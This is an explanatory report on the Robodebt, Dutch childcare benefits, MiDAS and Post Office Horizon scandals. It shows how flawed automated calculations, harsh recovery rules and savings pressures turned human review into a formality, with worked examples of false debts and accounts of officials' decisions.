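# Why human checkpoints failed in automated welfare and benefits scandals

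## The four systems and how each produced false accusations

In the Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits, MiDAS and Horizon scandals, official bodies relied on computer systems to decide that people owed them money or had defrauded them, and were wrong on a very large scale. Robodebt was an Australian programme for recovering welfare overpayments. In the Dutch affair, the tax office reclaimed childcare benefits from families over small gaps in payment or paperwork. MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, handled Michigan's unemployment claims, and the state used it to issue findings of fraud. Horizon is the accounting software of the British Post Office, which pursued the people who ran its branches for losses that existed only in the software.

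The four systems used different technology. Robodebt did arithmetic on tax records, Horizon is bookkeeping software, and MiDAS applied fixed rules to wage reports. Only the Dutch tax office used a model that learned from past cases, but the ruinous debts there came from a recovery rule that officials had adopted and applied themselves. In all four cases, many people could have stopped the system: officers, lawyers, judges, auditors and ministers.

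A *human checkpoint* is any point at which a person could examine, correct or stop a system's output before or after it harms someone, such as when a clerk opens a file, a judge hears an appeal or a minister signs a proposal. *Nominal review* formally takes place, but the reviewer lacks the information, time, authority or incentive to overturn the output. Even a conscientious officer is a nominal reviewer if she sees only the total on the screen and her manager counts closed cases.

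### Dates, operators and numbers

Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and ended in November 2019. Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran it, mostly through Centrelink, its welfare payments service, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a staff guidance page from DHS's successor, Services Australia, lists four named versions of the process. The best known is the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), used from July 2016, under which DHS raised most debts online without a compliance officer. DHS first sent recipients a letter about a gap between the income they had declared and the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If they did not explain the gap to its satisfaction, DHS sent a debt notice.

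The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found in its July 2023 report that the method was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. The government had stopped using it as the sole basis for debts on 19 November 2019, just before settling a Federal Court case about it.

Counts of Robodebt's victims vary because they measure different things. The figure of 866,857 in the Royal Commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), counts discrepancies between tax and welfare records over three financial years, rather than people or debts. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the OCI. When the government unwound the programme in 2020, it refunded about 381,000 people. That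 is probably the best official figure for the scale of the harm, but it includes some people who might have owed something on a proper calculation, because the government refunded every repaid debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging. It also seems to leave out people whose debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) began using MiDAS in October 2013. Claimants found to have committed fraud faced demands for repayment and penalties of up to four times the disputed sum. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and that the agency changed its procedures in 2015 after the error rate had reached 93 per cent. A January 2017 *Detroit Free Press* headline that Carr cites put the possible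 number of false fraud cases at 50,000. The number of cases may differ from the number of people because the agency could issue more than one finding against the same claimant. The class action settled in January 2024 covered only the roughly 3,000 people who qualified for it, not everyone the agency had accused.

In the Netherlands, the benefits department of the tax office used the method at issue to reclaim childcare benefit from the mid-2000s until 2019. An early government estimate put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. The number rose well beyond that once parents could apply for redress, because the estimate had missed many of them. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

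Horizon has the longest history. The Post Office began installing it in about September 1999 and has used some version of it ever since. The software came from ICL Pathway, later part of Fujitsu. Self-employed *subpostmasters* run most branches under contract, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls. It demanded repayment and, between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, also prosecuted subpostmasters itself in England and Wales. Public prosecutors brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland, some of them after 2013. A group of about 555 claimants won two High Court judgments against the Post Office in 2019, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute.

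The public inquiry into Horizon, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Information sheet for media*, but Williams gives no exact total of people wrongly accused. In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) wrote that "many hundreds" were wrongly convicted and "many thousands" wrongly held responsible for losses, and counted about 10,000 people eligible for redress. Newspapers usually give a figure of 1,000, but sometimes for prosecutions and sometimes for convictions. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, while another article in The Independent reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly "prosecuted and convicted". These figures can't both be exact, because Williams thinks courts acquitted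 about 7.5 per cent of those prosecuted, which would mean roughly 925 convictions from 1,000 prosecutions.

On paper, each case had human checkpoints before the accusation, after it and above the programme as a whole.

| Case | Before the accusation | When the accused objected | Over the programme as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | DHS compliance officers | Internal review by DHS; Administrative Appeals Tribunal | DSS lawyers; Commonwealth Ombudsman; Information Commissioner; Cabinet |
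| Dutch childcare benefits | Tax office staff who checked selected applications | Objection to the tax office; district courts; Council of State | Tax office lawyers; National Ombudsman; ministers and parliament |
| MiDAS | UIA claims staff | Redetermination by the UIA; administrative law judges | State Auditor General; US Department of Labor; legislature and governor |
| Horizon | Helpline staff; Post Office auditors, investigators and prosecuting lawyers | Civil and criminal courts | Fujitsu's support engineers; outside reviewers; Post Office board; ministers |

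Most of these people could have seen that something was wrong without understanding software. In all four cases, an ordinary document or one factual question to the right person would have exposed the error.

### Robodebt: a year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Australian income support is calculated fortnightly. Recipients report what they earned each fortnight, and the payment falls as earnings rise. But employers report to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) annually. In Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee that examined the programme in 2017 stressed that employers had to give the ATO only an annual total and did not have to state the period of employment.

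DHS sent the identities of welfare recipients to the ATO, which returned the income reported by employers for the people it could match with high confidence. The department's system compared each person's annual total with the sum of the fortnightly earnings they had declared. If the two differed, DHS wrote to the person and directed them to an online portal, where anyone who had kept payslips or bank statements from that year could enter their fortnightly earnings. For everyone else, the system used *income averaging*, which divided the annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year and treated the result as what the person had earned in each. If the employer had reported a shorter period of employment, the system usually spread the income over that period instead. It then recalculated every payment and counted anything paid above the new amount as a debt.

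People could end up with an averaged debt even if they responded. Some logged on, saw their employer's name and the correct amount for the year, and confirmed it. According to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, nobody had warned them that DHS would then use their answer to average that amount and raise a debt.

An example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total, and nothing in the other 13. She correctly receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight while out of work and none while in work. Suppose too that the first A$100 of income in a fortnight does not affect the benefit, each dollar between A$100 and A$250 reduces it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduces it by 60 cents.

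Averaging assigns her A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight. The reduction on that income is

0.5 × (250 − 100) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 250) = 75 + 450 = A$525,

which is more than the whole benefit.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit correctly paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
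| Benefit due on averaged income | A$0 | A$0 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$500 |

The supposed debt is 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, but she owes nothing. She declared her income truthfully every fortnight, and her annual total matches the tax office's to the dollar. In a real case, some discrepancy would have to trigger the letter, but it could be small or come from a matching error, and once averaging began, it recalculated the whole period.

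The real rates in late 2016 were close to these round numbers. Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* gives A$528.70 a fortnight for a single person without children on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit. The free area was A$104, and the higher reduction rate began at A$254. An averaged income of A$1,000 would therefore have cut the payment by A$75 + A$447.60 = A$522.60, leaving A$6.10 a fortnight. Because the real benefit was higher than in the example, the false debt would also have been larger, at 13 × A$522.60 = A$6,793.80. DHS could also add a 10 per cent penalty, for a total of about A$7,473.

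This example is simplified. The 2016 debts concerned earlier years, which had their own rates, and the example ignores Working Credit, which let people who had been out of work earn somewhat more before their payment fell. Students had a much higher free area, A$433, so the same averaged income would have cut a single student's Austudy payment by A$331.60 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that still makes a false debt of A$4,310.80, before any allowance for the student's unused free area from earlier fortnights.

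Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earns the same amount in every fortnight of the period. It can also be harmless where the employer has stated the period of work correctly. In the example, spreading A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights worked gives A$2,000 in each and no debt. But DHS could not tell from the tax record which people fell into these groups. According to the Senate committee's chapter, 49.1 per cent of the income records that the ATO passed on in 2016 listed the employment as full-year. Some of those people had worked all year, while others had worked only part of it but their employer had put down the full year.

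The programme assumed steady earnings, so even correct start and end dates did not help much when pay varied between them, as it did for many people on benefits. An article at Austaxpolicy cites official statistics for 2014 in which nearly 40 per cent of casual workers did not work the same hours each week and around 53 per cent had pay that changed from one pay period to the next. Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy, wrote in ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that Australian governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work.

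The OCI also had software faults. It sometimes deleted income that a person had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it treated two versions of an employer's name as different employers. Fixing all of these faults would not have corrected the main error.

Payslips or the employer's payroll record for the period would have exposed a false debt in minutes, because they showed in which fortnights the person had earned the money. Before Robodebt, DHS officers examined about 20,000 files a year. They asked recipients when they had earned the money and, where necessary, required employers to supply details. In 2009–10, according to the Parliament of Australia, 25.5 per cent of the discrepancies disappeared at this stage because the recipient or the employer could show that the payments had been correct. Under the OCI, the department sent out 10,000 to 20,000 letters a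 week and left recipients to establish when they had earned the money.

### MiDAS: quarterly wages against weekly claims

Michigan's error was similar to Australia's, but the wage totals covered a shorter period. American employers report one wage total per worker to their state each quarter, covering 13 weeks. People who claim unemployment benefits report each week whether they worked and what they earned. MiDAS compared the two sets of records and could flag a claimant for suspected undeclared income if an employer had reported wages for her in a quarter when she also drew benefits.

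But anyone who loses a job in the middle of a quarter will legitimately have both wages and benefits in that quarter. To compare the quarterly total with a weekly claim, the agency had to decide which weeks the wages belonged to, and the report did not contain that information. According to claimants who sued the agency in a federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the system divided the quarter's wages equally among the weeks, a method known as "income spreading."

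In another illustrative case, a worker earns US$1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her employer correctly reports US$7,800. That averages US$600 a week over the 13-week quarter, so the comparison shows US$600 of undeclared wages in each of the seven weeks for which she truthfully reported none. A bonus or back pay that arrives after the job ends can produce the same pattern.

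Under Robodebt, Australia generally accused people of owing a debt and added a penalty. Michigan's UIA went further and accused claimants of fraud, which requires that the claimant *knowingly* gave false information or withheld the truth. A mismatch between two wage figures cannot establish that, because even a real mismatch may come from a misread question, a wrong date or an employer's clerical mistake. In many cases MiDAS issued the finding of fraud without a human decision, a practice called *auto-adjudication*, so no official had considered the claimant's state of mind.

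Week-by-week payroll records would have settled most such cases, and often the date of the last day at work would have been enough. The agency's own files did not show which weeks the wages covered, but a UIA officer could have asked the employer. Carr reports that when lawyers for the accused began to contest the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support them.

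### The Netherlands: a whole year's benefit for a missing part

In Australia and Michigan, the authorities assigned correct totals to the wrong weeks. The Dutch tax office could arrive at an absurd debt even with correct figures, because it drew the wrong conclusion from a small shortfall.

Dutch childcare benefit covers a share of a family's childcare costs, a large share for low earners, and the parents pay the rest. The tax office pays the benefit in advance, in monthly instalments based on the parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and settles the difference after the end of the year, when the real figures are available. This makes some repayment normal, but it also means that a family can receive thousands of euros, pass the money on to a childcare provider, and learn a year or more later that the tax office considers the payments provisional and wants them back.

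If parents could not show that they had paid their own share in full, or if part of the required paperwork was missing, the office reclaimed the entire benefit for the year, which is called *all-or-nothing recovery*. The office read the law to mean that a parent who had not met all the conditions was entitled to nothing, and that it therefore could not award part of the sum.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 90 per cent. The parents receive €9,000 in advances and should pay €1,000 themselves, but they pay only €800. A proportionate calculation would give them 90 per cent of the €9,800 that the provider received, or €8,820, and the tax office would reclaim €180. Under all-or-nothing recovery it reclaimed €9,000, fifty times as much. A parent who had paid everything but could not find the proof also had to repay the full benefit. The Council of State, the country's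 highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law for years and abandoned it in October 2019.

From 2013, the office also used a *risk classification model* to select benefit applications for manual checking. The model learned from earlier applications, scored new ones, and passed those with the highest scores to staff, who did not know what had produced the scores. It affected who had to produce a year's worth of contracts and bank statements, while the rule of all-or-nothing recovery determined what happened to those who could not. The model did not calculate debts, so accounts that treat it as the cause of the affair, as some do, get the mechanism wrong. If the office had switched it off and checked families at random, the rule would have ruined other families. Under a fairer rule, many of the same checks would have led to bills of a few hundred euros, although the bias in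 selection would still have been wrong.

An official could have compared the provider's annual statement with the parents' bank statements to see how much care the child had received and how much of it the family had paid for. The difference was the amount the family had actually failed to pay. In many cases the tax office had enough documents to work this out, or could have got them from the provider. The main question was therefore why a gap of €180 should lead to a bill for €9,000.

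### Horizon: shortages that existed only in the accounts

Staff at a post office branch enter each stamp sale, cash payout, deposit and bill payment into Horizon. Horizon calculates how much cash the branch should hold by adding what came in to the opening balance and subtracting what went out. At the end of the accounting period, the subpostmaster counts the cash. If the count falls below the amount Horizon calculated, the difference is called a *Horizon shortfall*.

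The count compares the cash with the records without checking that the records are correct. If the software enters a £1,000 receipt twice, the expected balance is £1,000 too high, and an honest branch comes up £1,000 short, which looks exactly like theft on the screen.

According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, some Fujitsu employees knew before the roll-out began that Horizon could produce false gains and losses. Mr Justice Fraser, the judge in the subpostmasters' group litigation, examined the faults one by one in his *Horizon Issues* judgment of December 2019. Two of them show how a software error became a loss in the accounts.

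The Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk, Scotland, affected the first version of Horizon. In that version, each counter in a branch kept its own copy of the records, and the software copied new entries between counters. Sometimes the copying stalled, so a transfer of cash or stock that a clerk had accepted at one counter still showed as waiting at another. If someone accepted it there too, the accounts recorded the transfer twice. In 2005 this left the Falkirk branch with an apparent loss of about £3,500. The fault had by then affected branches for years, and Fujitsu did not release a correction until 2006.

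The Dalmellington bug affected Horizon Online, the version that replaced the original in 2010. It was discovered in October 2015, when a branch in Ayrshire sent cash to a smaller outlet. Cash travelled in barcoded pouches, which the recipient scanned to add the money to the outlet's accounts. This time the screen failed to close, so the user pressed the key again, and each press recorded the same £8,000 pouch again. After four entries the accounts showed £32,000 received. The outlet had only £8,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches over five years.

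Most of the 112 duplicates had been fairly easy to correct, because a single pouch cannot arrive four times and the repeated barcode revealed the error. That is some reassurance about this bug, but much less about Horizon as a whole, because a duplicate without such an obvious marker would leave the subpostmaster with a shortfall and no clue to its cause.

Fujitsu could also change a branch's accounts remotely. Its support engineers needed some access to repair damaged records, but they had more than the Post Office admitted for many years. In the first version of Horizon, engineers could insert transactions through a branch's own counter, which could look as though someone in the branch had entered them. In Horizon Online, they had a tool for adding correcting transactions, and a few staff could alter or delete data in the central database. Fraser found that they could do all this without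 the subpostmaster's knowledge.

Remote access mattered because of how the Post Office argued its cases, even if no engineer stole money. The Post Office reasoned that the records were reliable and that only the branch could have made the entries, so the subpostmaster or an employee must have taken the cash. The first premise fails if the software has a bug, and the second fails if someone outside the branch can change its records. A missing sum could still be theft, but the Horizon figures alone were not enough to show it.

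An investigator could have checked a shortfall against several records held outside the branch. The cash centre recorded how many pouches it had sent, and a bank or other outside client would have its own record of a disputed deposit or payment. Fujitsu kept detailed audit data on branch transactions and a log of known errors that its engineers used to diagnose faults. An auditor with no technical training could have asked whether any record outside Horizon confirmed the loss. Fujitsu was the party to ask who had made a given entry, and from where. A subpostmaster could not answer either question from the branch, where the screen showed the balance and the sum owing.

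## Savings targets and anti-fraud politics

Payslips, payroll records and bank statements would have exposed the false debts, but paying staff to collect and read them costs money. The Australian government had counted the savings from skipping that work in its Budget before Robodebt's online letters went out. Dutch anti-fraud teams had to recover enough money to cover their own costs, Michigan charged penalties several times larger than the sums in dispute, and the Post Office needed outsiders to trust its accounts. The surviving records are fairly good evidence of how these interests affected particular decisions, but much weaker evidence of what anyone privately wanted.

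### Robodebt: a saving that depended on not checking

The proposal grew out of a backlog. In November 2014 Jan Bailey, a DHS manager, told colleagues that the department had 260,000 tax matches for a single year and enough staff to review about 30,000 in the usual way, by checking with the employer or the recipient. She described a new method of calculating debts automatically, without asking employers. Mark Withnell, who ran the division responsible for payment integrity, replied that the savings over four years "will likely approach $1b". These emails appear in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred for investigation.

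The first draft of the budget proposal, in December, gave the number of cases as 866,857 but had a row of crosses in place of the saving. By 9 January 2015 the estimated saving was A$1.2 billion gross, or about A$1,384 a case. At 30,000 reviews a year, officers could have reviewed 120,000 cases, about one in seven, in the four years planned for the measure.

There is no reliable figure for the staff time a proper check took, but at a hypothetical A$500 each, checks on the whole pool would have cost A$433 million, more than a third of the gross saving. They would also have shown that some people owed nothing. The Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times describes minimal contact with DHS staff as "vital to the anticipated savings".

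The estimate probably also included some error from averaging. When DHS staff applied averaging to records from 2010–11, it produced a debt in 94 per cent of cases. Officers who checked discrepancies by hand in 2009–10 had found no overpayment in about a quarter of them, even though the department had chosen the files most likely to contain one. Another DHS paper recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent.

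In a teleconference on 22 January 2015, Andrew Whitecross of DSS told Withnell that officers would still need more information to establish when a person had earned the money. He added that small discrepancies were unlikely to reflect misreporting and were not worth investigating, so DHS could not realistically count them as savings. According to Whitecross, whose account nobody contradicted, Withnell did not dispute these criticisms but replied that DHS lacked the staff to collect the information and would not reach A$1.2 billion if it left out the smaller discrepancies and the people who had been on benefits for only part of the period.

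The next day Withnell wrote to his superior, Malisa Golightly, that DHS could still carry out the measure under existing arrangements, "just at a higher cost". She replied that they might keep this "up our sleeve" in case they needed it. Both officials therefore knew of a more expensive alternative to changing the law. Withnell's explanation about staffing was true but incomplete. DHS did have a backlog, with 260,000 matches and capacity for 30,000, but it could have offered the minister a smaller saving, and DSS had recommended lower figures.

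A smaller saving would also have caused trouble for other proposals. According to the January brief for Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, the savings from this proposal would more than cover the cost of all the others. The version that went to Cabinet in March still listed 866,857 reviews and put the gross saving at A$1.1 billion. It did not mention averaging and said that the way income was assessed would not change. The Royal Commission thought the figures showed that the proposal still relied on averaging, because nobody closely involved could have believed that a fundamentally different method would produce almost the same number of reviews and almost the same saving.

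In the May 2015 Budget, the government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. The 2015 mid-year budget update extended the measure to the income years 2013–14 and 2014–15, and the 2016–17 mid-year update added the next three. The Royal Commission thought that DHS pursued so many past years because of a mistaken inference. DHS had found hundreds of thousands of discrepancies in those years and seems to have assumed that they meant large debts. But a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and the 20,000 or so files that officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

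According to the Royal Commission's final figures, reported by AAP, the scheme was meant to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. One reason for this result is that the online system worked so badly that DHS had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries. The department therefore paid for many of the staff it had planned to do without, but it did not use them to check debts before raising them.

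### The "welfare cop" and the pressure inside the departments

The coalition government elected in 2013 ranked budget control and debt reduction second among its priorities. Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014, and a week later he asked Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, for options to protect the welfare system, particularly against fraud. In an interview in January 2015, he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". DHS had been working on the income-matching idea since the previous year, so Morrison did not originate it, but he was eager for a proposal and officials already had one.

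Officials changed the language of the brief to suit him. Withnell told Golightly that he had made the wording about a planned fraud taskforce "more 'aggressive' and punchy", and Campbell praised a later draft as "much more 'punchy'". In the Budget, the government placed income matching beside Taskforce Integrity, a unit with seconded federal police officers, and ministers often mentioned the two together. This blurred the distinction between fraud and overpayment, which can come from an honest mistake. The Royal Commission heard evidence that actual welfare fraud was tiny.

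Accounts differ on what the politicians wanted. The New Daily's *Morrison ‘looking for problems’ to justify welfare cuts* (2023) reports testimony from Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of DSS, that policy discussions tended to start from "finding cost savings" and rarely from a problem. Morrison told the Royal Commission that he had been concerned with fraud. Wilson also testified that Golightly had told her Morrison wanted the measure to go ahead without new legislation. This evidence is second-hand, and Golightly died before the Royal Commission began. Similarly, Payne's notes of a conversation with Golightly on 2 February include the words "cracking down", followed by a question about what they could do without legislating.

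The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading DSS officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that Wilson had done so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The finding against Wilson is a reason for some caution about her account of the ministers, though it concerns a different event.

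The pace of the work also limited scrutiny. Morrison approved further development on 20 February 2015. Six days later Scott Britton, a DHS manager, told his staff that the proposal had to be fully costed and supported by stakeholders by Monday, a deadline he called "unprecedented". Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, which left ministers very little opportunity to ask how an annual wage total could establish a fortnightly debt.

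Once the programme was running, decision-makers measured its success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved, according to a finding in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Throughout 2016 senior managers reported record numbers to the minister but left staff concerns and system problems out of their briefings. By these measures a false debt counted towards the programme's success, and an officer who spent a day disproving one reduced both the number of reviews completed and the savings.

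The Australian Public Service Commission, which examined the conduct of individual officials, observed that many of them were highly experienced and had impeccable reputations, yet had focused solely on delivering savings by reducing welfare fraud. The Department of Finance, which agrees costings across government, could challenge the savings estimate. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare departments document the assumptions behind such estimates and give Finance the underlying data so that it could test them properly.

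### The Netherlands: the Bulgarian fraud and teams that had to pay for themselves

In April 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs had been bringing people from Bulgaria for short visits, registering them at Dutch addresses and claiming benefits in their names. The tax office paid in advance, so the claimants could return to Bulgaria with the money before an official looked at the file. The known loss was about €4 million, mainly from healthcare and rent benefits rather than childcare benefit.

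The political reaction was much larger than the loss. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax office, survived a vote of no confidence, and parties across parliament demanded tougher controls. The cabinet formed a ministerial committee on fraud, led by Prime Minister Mark Rutte. A law in force from January 2014 gave the tax office more room to delay or withhold advance payments. The office also created a team to pursue "facilitators", such as childcare agencies it suspected of helping parents make false claims.

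The money for extra anti-fraud staff came with a business case that required their work to recover its own cost. This gave all-or-nothing recovery a financial advantage over proportionate recovery. In the earlier example, the office's rule turned a family's €200 payment gap into a demand for €9,000, whereas a proportionate demand would have been €180. If an investigator costs €60,000 a year, she covers her cost with seven demands of €9,000 but needs 334 of €180. The business case therefore rewarded large demands whether or not anyone had established fraud.

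The tax office's rule was years older than the Bulgarian affair, and officials maintained that the law left them no choice, so it would be wrong to conclude that the office adopted it to save money. The main change after 2013 was that the office pursued families on a larger scale and with more suspicion. Politicians defended themselves by saying that everyone had wanted a hard line on fraud. That is a fair description of parliament in 2013, and *Ongekend onrecht* criticised parliament for its part in making the law so harsh. It also criticised the cabinet, the tax office and the courts.

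### Michigan: debt, penalties and a growing fund

US states pay unemployment benefits from trust funds financed by employers, and can borrow from the federal government when the funds run out. Carr reports that Michigan's unemployment peaked at 15.3 per cent in the Great Recession and that the UIA owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010. The state's Auditor General had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The stated aims of MiDAS were to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, so the agency was partly responding to the Auditor General's criticism.

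The penalties were unusually high. A claimant found to have obtained less than US$500 by fraud owed a penalty of twice that amount on a first finding. For US$500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount. Claimants also had to repay the benefits, and the agency could add interest. Federal law required states to charge a penalty of at least 15 per cent. If the worker in the earlier example, whom MiDAS wrongly flagged for seven weeks, had been drawing the state's maximum benefit of US$362 a week, she would have faced a demand for US$2,534 in benefits and US$10,136 in penalties, a total of US$12,670. The federal minimum penalty would have been US$380.

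The UIA's penalty fund grew from US$3.1 million to US$155 million in about five years. The state kept this money separate from the trust fund and could spend it on administration. The UIA therefore gained financially from findings of fraud, including false ones, and lost both the repayment and the penalty when a reviewer overturned a finding.

The federal debt explains less of the scandal than some accounts suggest. Michigan had refinanced its loans by selling bonds before MiDAS went live, and employers were paying off the bonds through a special charge. The debt and the audit criticism help explain why the state wanted a system that found more fraud, but they do not show that officials knew the findings were false or kept the system running for the penalties. However, the fund grew fiftyfold while unemployment was falling, a warning sign that the agency's managers and the legislature could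 recognize without understanding the software. In 2017 the legislature cut the penalty for a first finding to the amount of the overpayment.

### The Post Office: subsidy, separation and Horizon's good name

Horizon began partly as an anti-fraud project. The original 1996 contract included a payment card to replace the paper books people used to collect welfare benefits at post offices, because criminals could steal or forge the books. The government cancelled the card in May 1999, but the Post Office went ahead with the branch accounting system.

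The Post Office was part of Royal Mail until April 2012, when it became a separate state-owned company ahead of Royal Mail's privatisation the following year. The Post Office depended on public money to keep unprofitable branches open. The government committed £1.34 billion for the four years from 2011 and another £640 million for the three years from 2015, and expected the company to need less subsidy over time. To earn more, the Post Office had to sell counter services to banks, government departments and other clients, whose transactions went through Horizon.

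Post Office managers also knew that admitting doubt would endanger old convictions. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior accounting manager, wrote an internal paper defending Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that if it appeared to doubt the system, it would have to halt its prosecutions and face questions about past ones. Ismay later told the public inquiry that his superiors had asked him for reasons to be confident in Horizon, not for a balanced investigation. That October, after a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra, a Post Office lawyer said they hoped the case would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing" bandwagon.

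An email exchange from July 2013 comes closest to showing that concern for reputation influenced a decision. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, was considering a review of false-accounting cases from the previous five to ten years. Mark Davies, her communications director, advised that this would put the story on the front pages, and she replied that she would take his "steer". The wider review did not take place. Vennells told the inquiry that she understood how the emails looked but did not recall deciding against a review, and that she had been too trusting of her advisers. The emails show that she received and welcomed publicity advice on a question of possible wrongful convictions, but not how much weight it had beside her lawyers' advice.

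Lower-level staff also had financial incentives. Gary Thomas, a former investigator, told the inquiry that staff had bonus objectives tied to recovering losses, and accepted that these had influenced how he worked. If an investigator found that a software fault had caused a loss, there was nothing to recover from the subpostmaster.

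## Robodebt and Michigan: human officers taken out of the decision

To reach the savings it had promised, DHS had to review hundreds of thousands of cases with far less staff time for each. So in July 2015 its compliance officers stopped asking employers for payroll records, and a year later DHS introduced the OCI. Michigan's UIA made a similar change in October 2013, when MiDAS began issuing findings of fraud. Both agencies later brought staff back, but DHS kept averaging people's income for almost three years after it did.

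| Robodebt version | Payroll records from employers | Officer's part | If the recipient gave no fortnightly figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Officer demanded them where needed | Handled the whole case | Officer averaged only as a last resort |
| Interim process, July 2015 | DHS stopped asking | Took calls and calculated debts | Officer averaged |
| OCI, July 2016 | DHS did not ask | Dealt with answers the software rejected | Software averaged and issued the debt |
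| Revised system, February 2017 | DHS still left this mainly to recipients | Took over disputed and complicated cases | DHS still averaged |

### What a compliance officer did before 2015

As acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017) described each version of the process up to early 2017 in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. Much of his information came from DHS, and the Royal Commission later criticised DHS staff for misleading his office. But the Commission's own account of how the officers' work changed agrees with his on the main points.

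Matching with tax records produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. DHS ranked them by risk, using the size of the discrepancy and the time the person had spent on benefits, and gave the top 20,000 or so to compliance officers.

The officer started by checking the file. They could resolve some mismatches quickly, such as when a recipient had declared wages under a shop's trading name and the employer had reported them under its company name. A search of the business register would show that both names belonged to the same business.

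If there still seemed to be an overpayment, the officer sent the recipient a legal notice requiring payslips or other proof. DHS could suspend the payments of a current recipient who ignored the notice, and a former recipient who ignored it without a reasonable excuse risked up to 12 months in prison. If the recipient didn't reply or the reply was inadequate, the officer used DHS's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. She then entered the earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator called Multical, which showed whether DHS had paid too much. She could add the 10 per cent penalty only if she was satisfied that the person had withheld or misstated their income without a reasonable excuse.

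Computers therefore already did the matching and the arithmetic. The officer's job was to find out when the person had earned the money.

DHS told Glenn that it had averaged income since the early 1980s, but its guidelines allowed this only after officers had tried "every possible means" of getting the real figures. They also warned that averaging would give the wrong result for someone who had worked only part of the year. According to the Royal Commission extracts published by Self Employed Australia, officers had often used averaging when the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. Some old debts may still have been wrong despite these checks.

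### 2015: officers stayed but stopped asking employers

DHS tested the new approach on about 2,600 people in 2015. Staff at one site had the averaged earnings ready before the recipient rang, while staff at another did the averaging during the call. In a second phase, call-centre staff calculated the simpler debts on the phone and passed the harder ones to a processing team.

Only 40 per cent of recipients got in touch after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figures, which usually contained only an annual total. That left about 20 per cent of recipients who might have told DHS something new about individual fortnights. Yet 69.6 per cent of the reviews ended in a debt, with a mean of A$2,546. The Royal Commission thought the pilot should have alarmed DHS, because it implied that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce averaged debts that were probably inaccurate.

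DHS's report on the pilot recorded that appeals were below the usual rate. Review officers had finished eight of the 45 appeals and changed the result in seven, mostly because of slight miscalculations. Eight appeals are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they were a good reason to check a sample of the debts that nobody had appealed.

On 1 July 2015 DHS began what it called the interim process, with 100,000 cases. Officers still handled every case, but they no longer sent legal notices to recipients or asked employers for payroll records. DHS wrote to the recipient, gave a phone number, and allowed 21 days for a reply. If the reply was missing or incomplete, the officer averaged the recipient's annual income and raised the debt by hand.

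The officer could still help people who rang by listening to their explanation, telling them what to look for and entering the correct earnings. Otherwise, she did the same calculation that the software would later do, using the same annual total.

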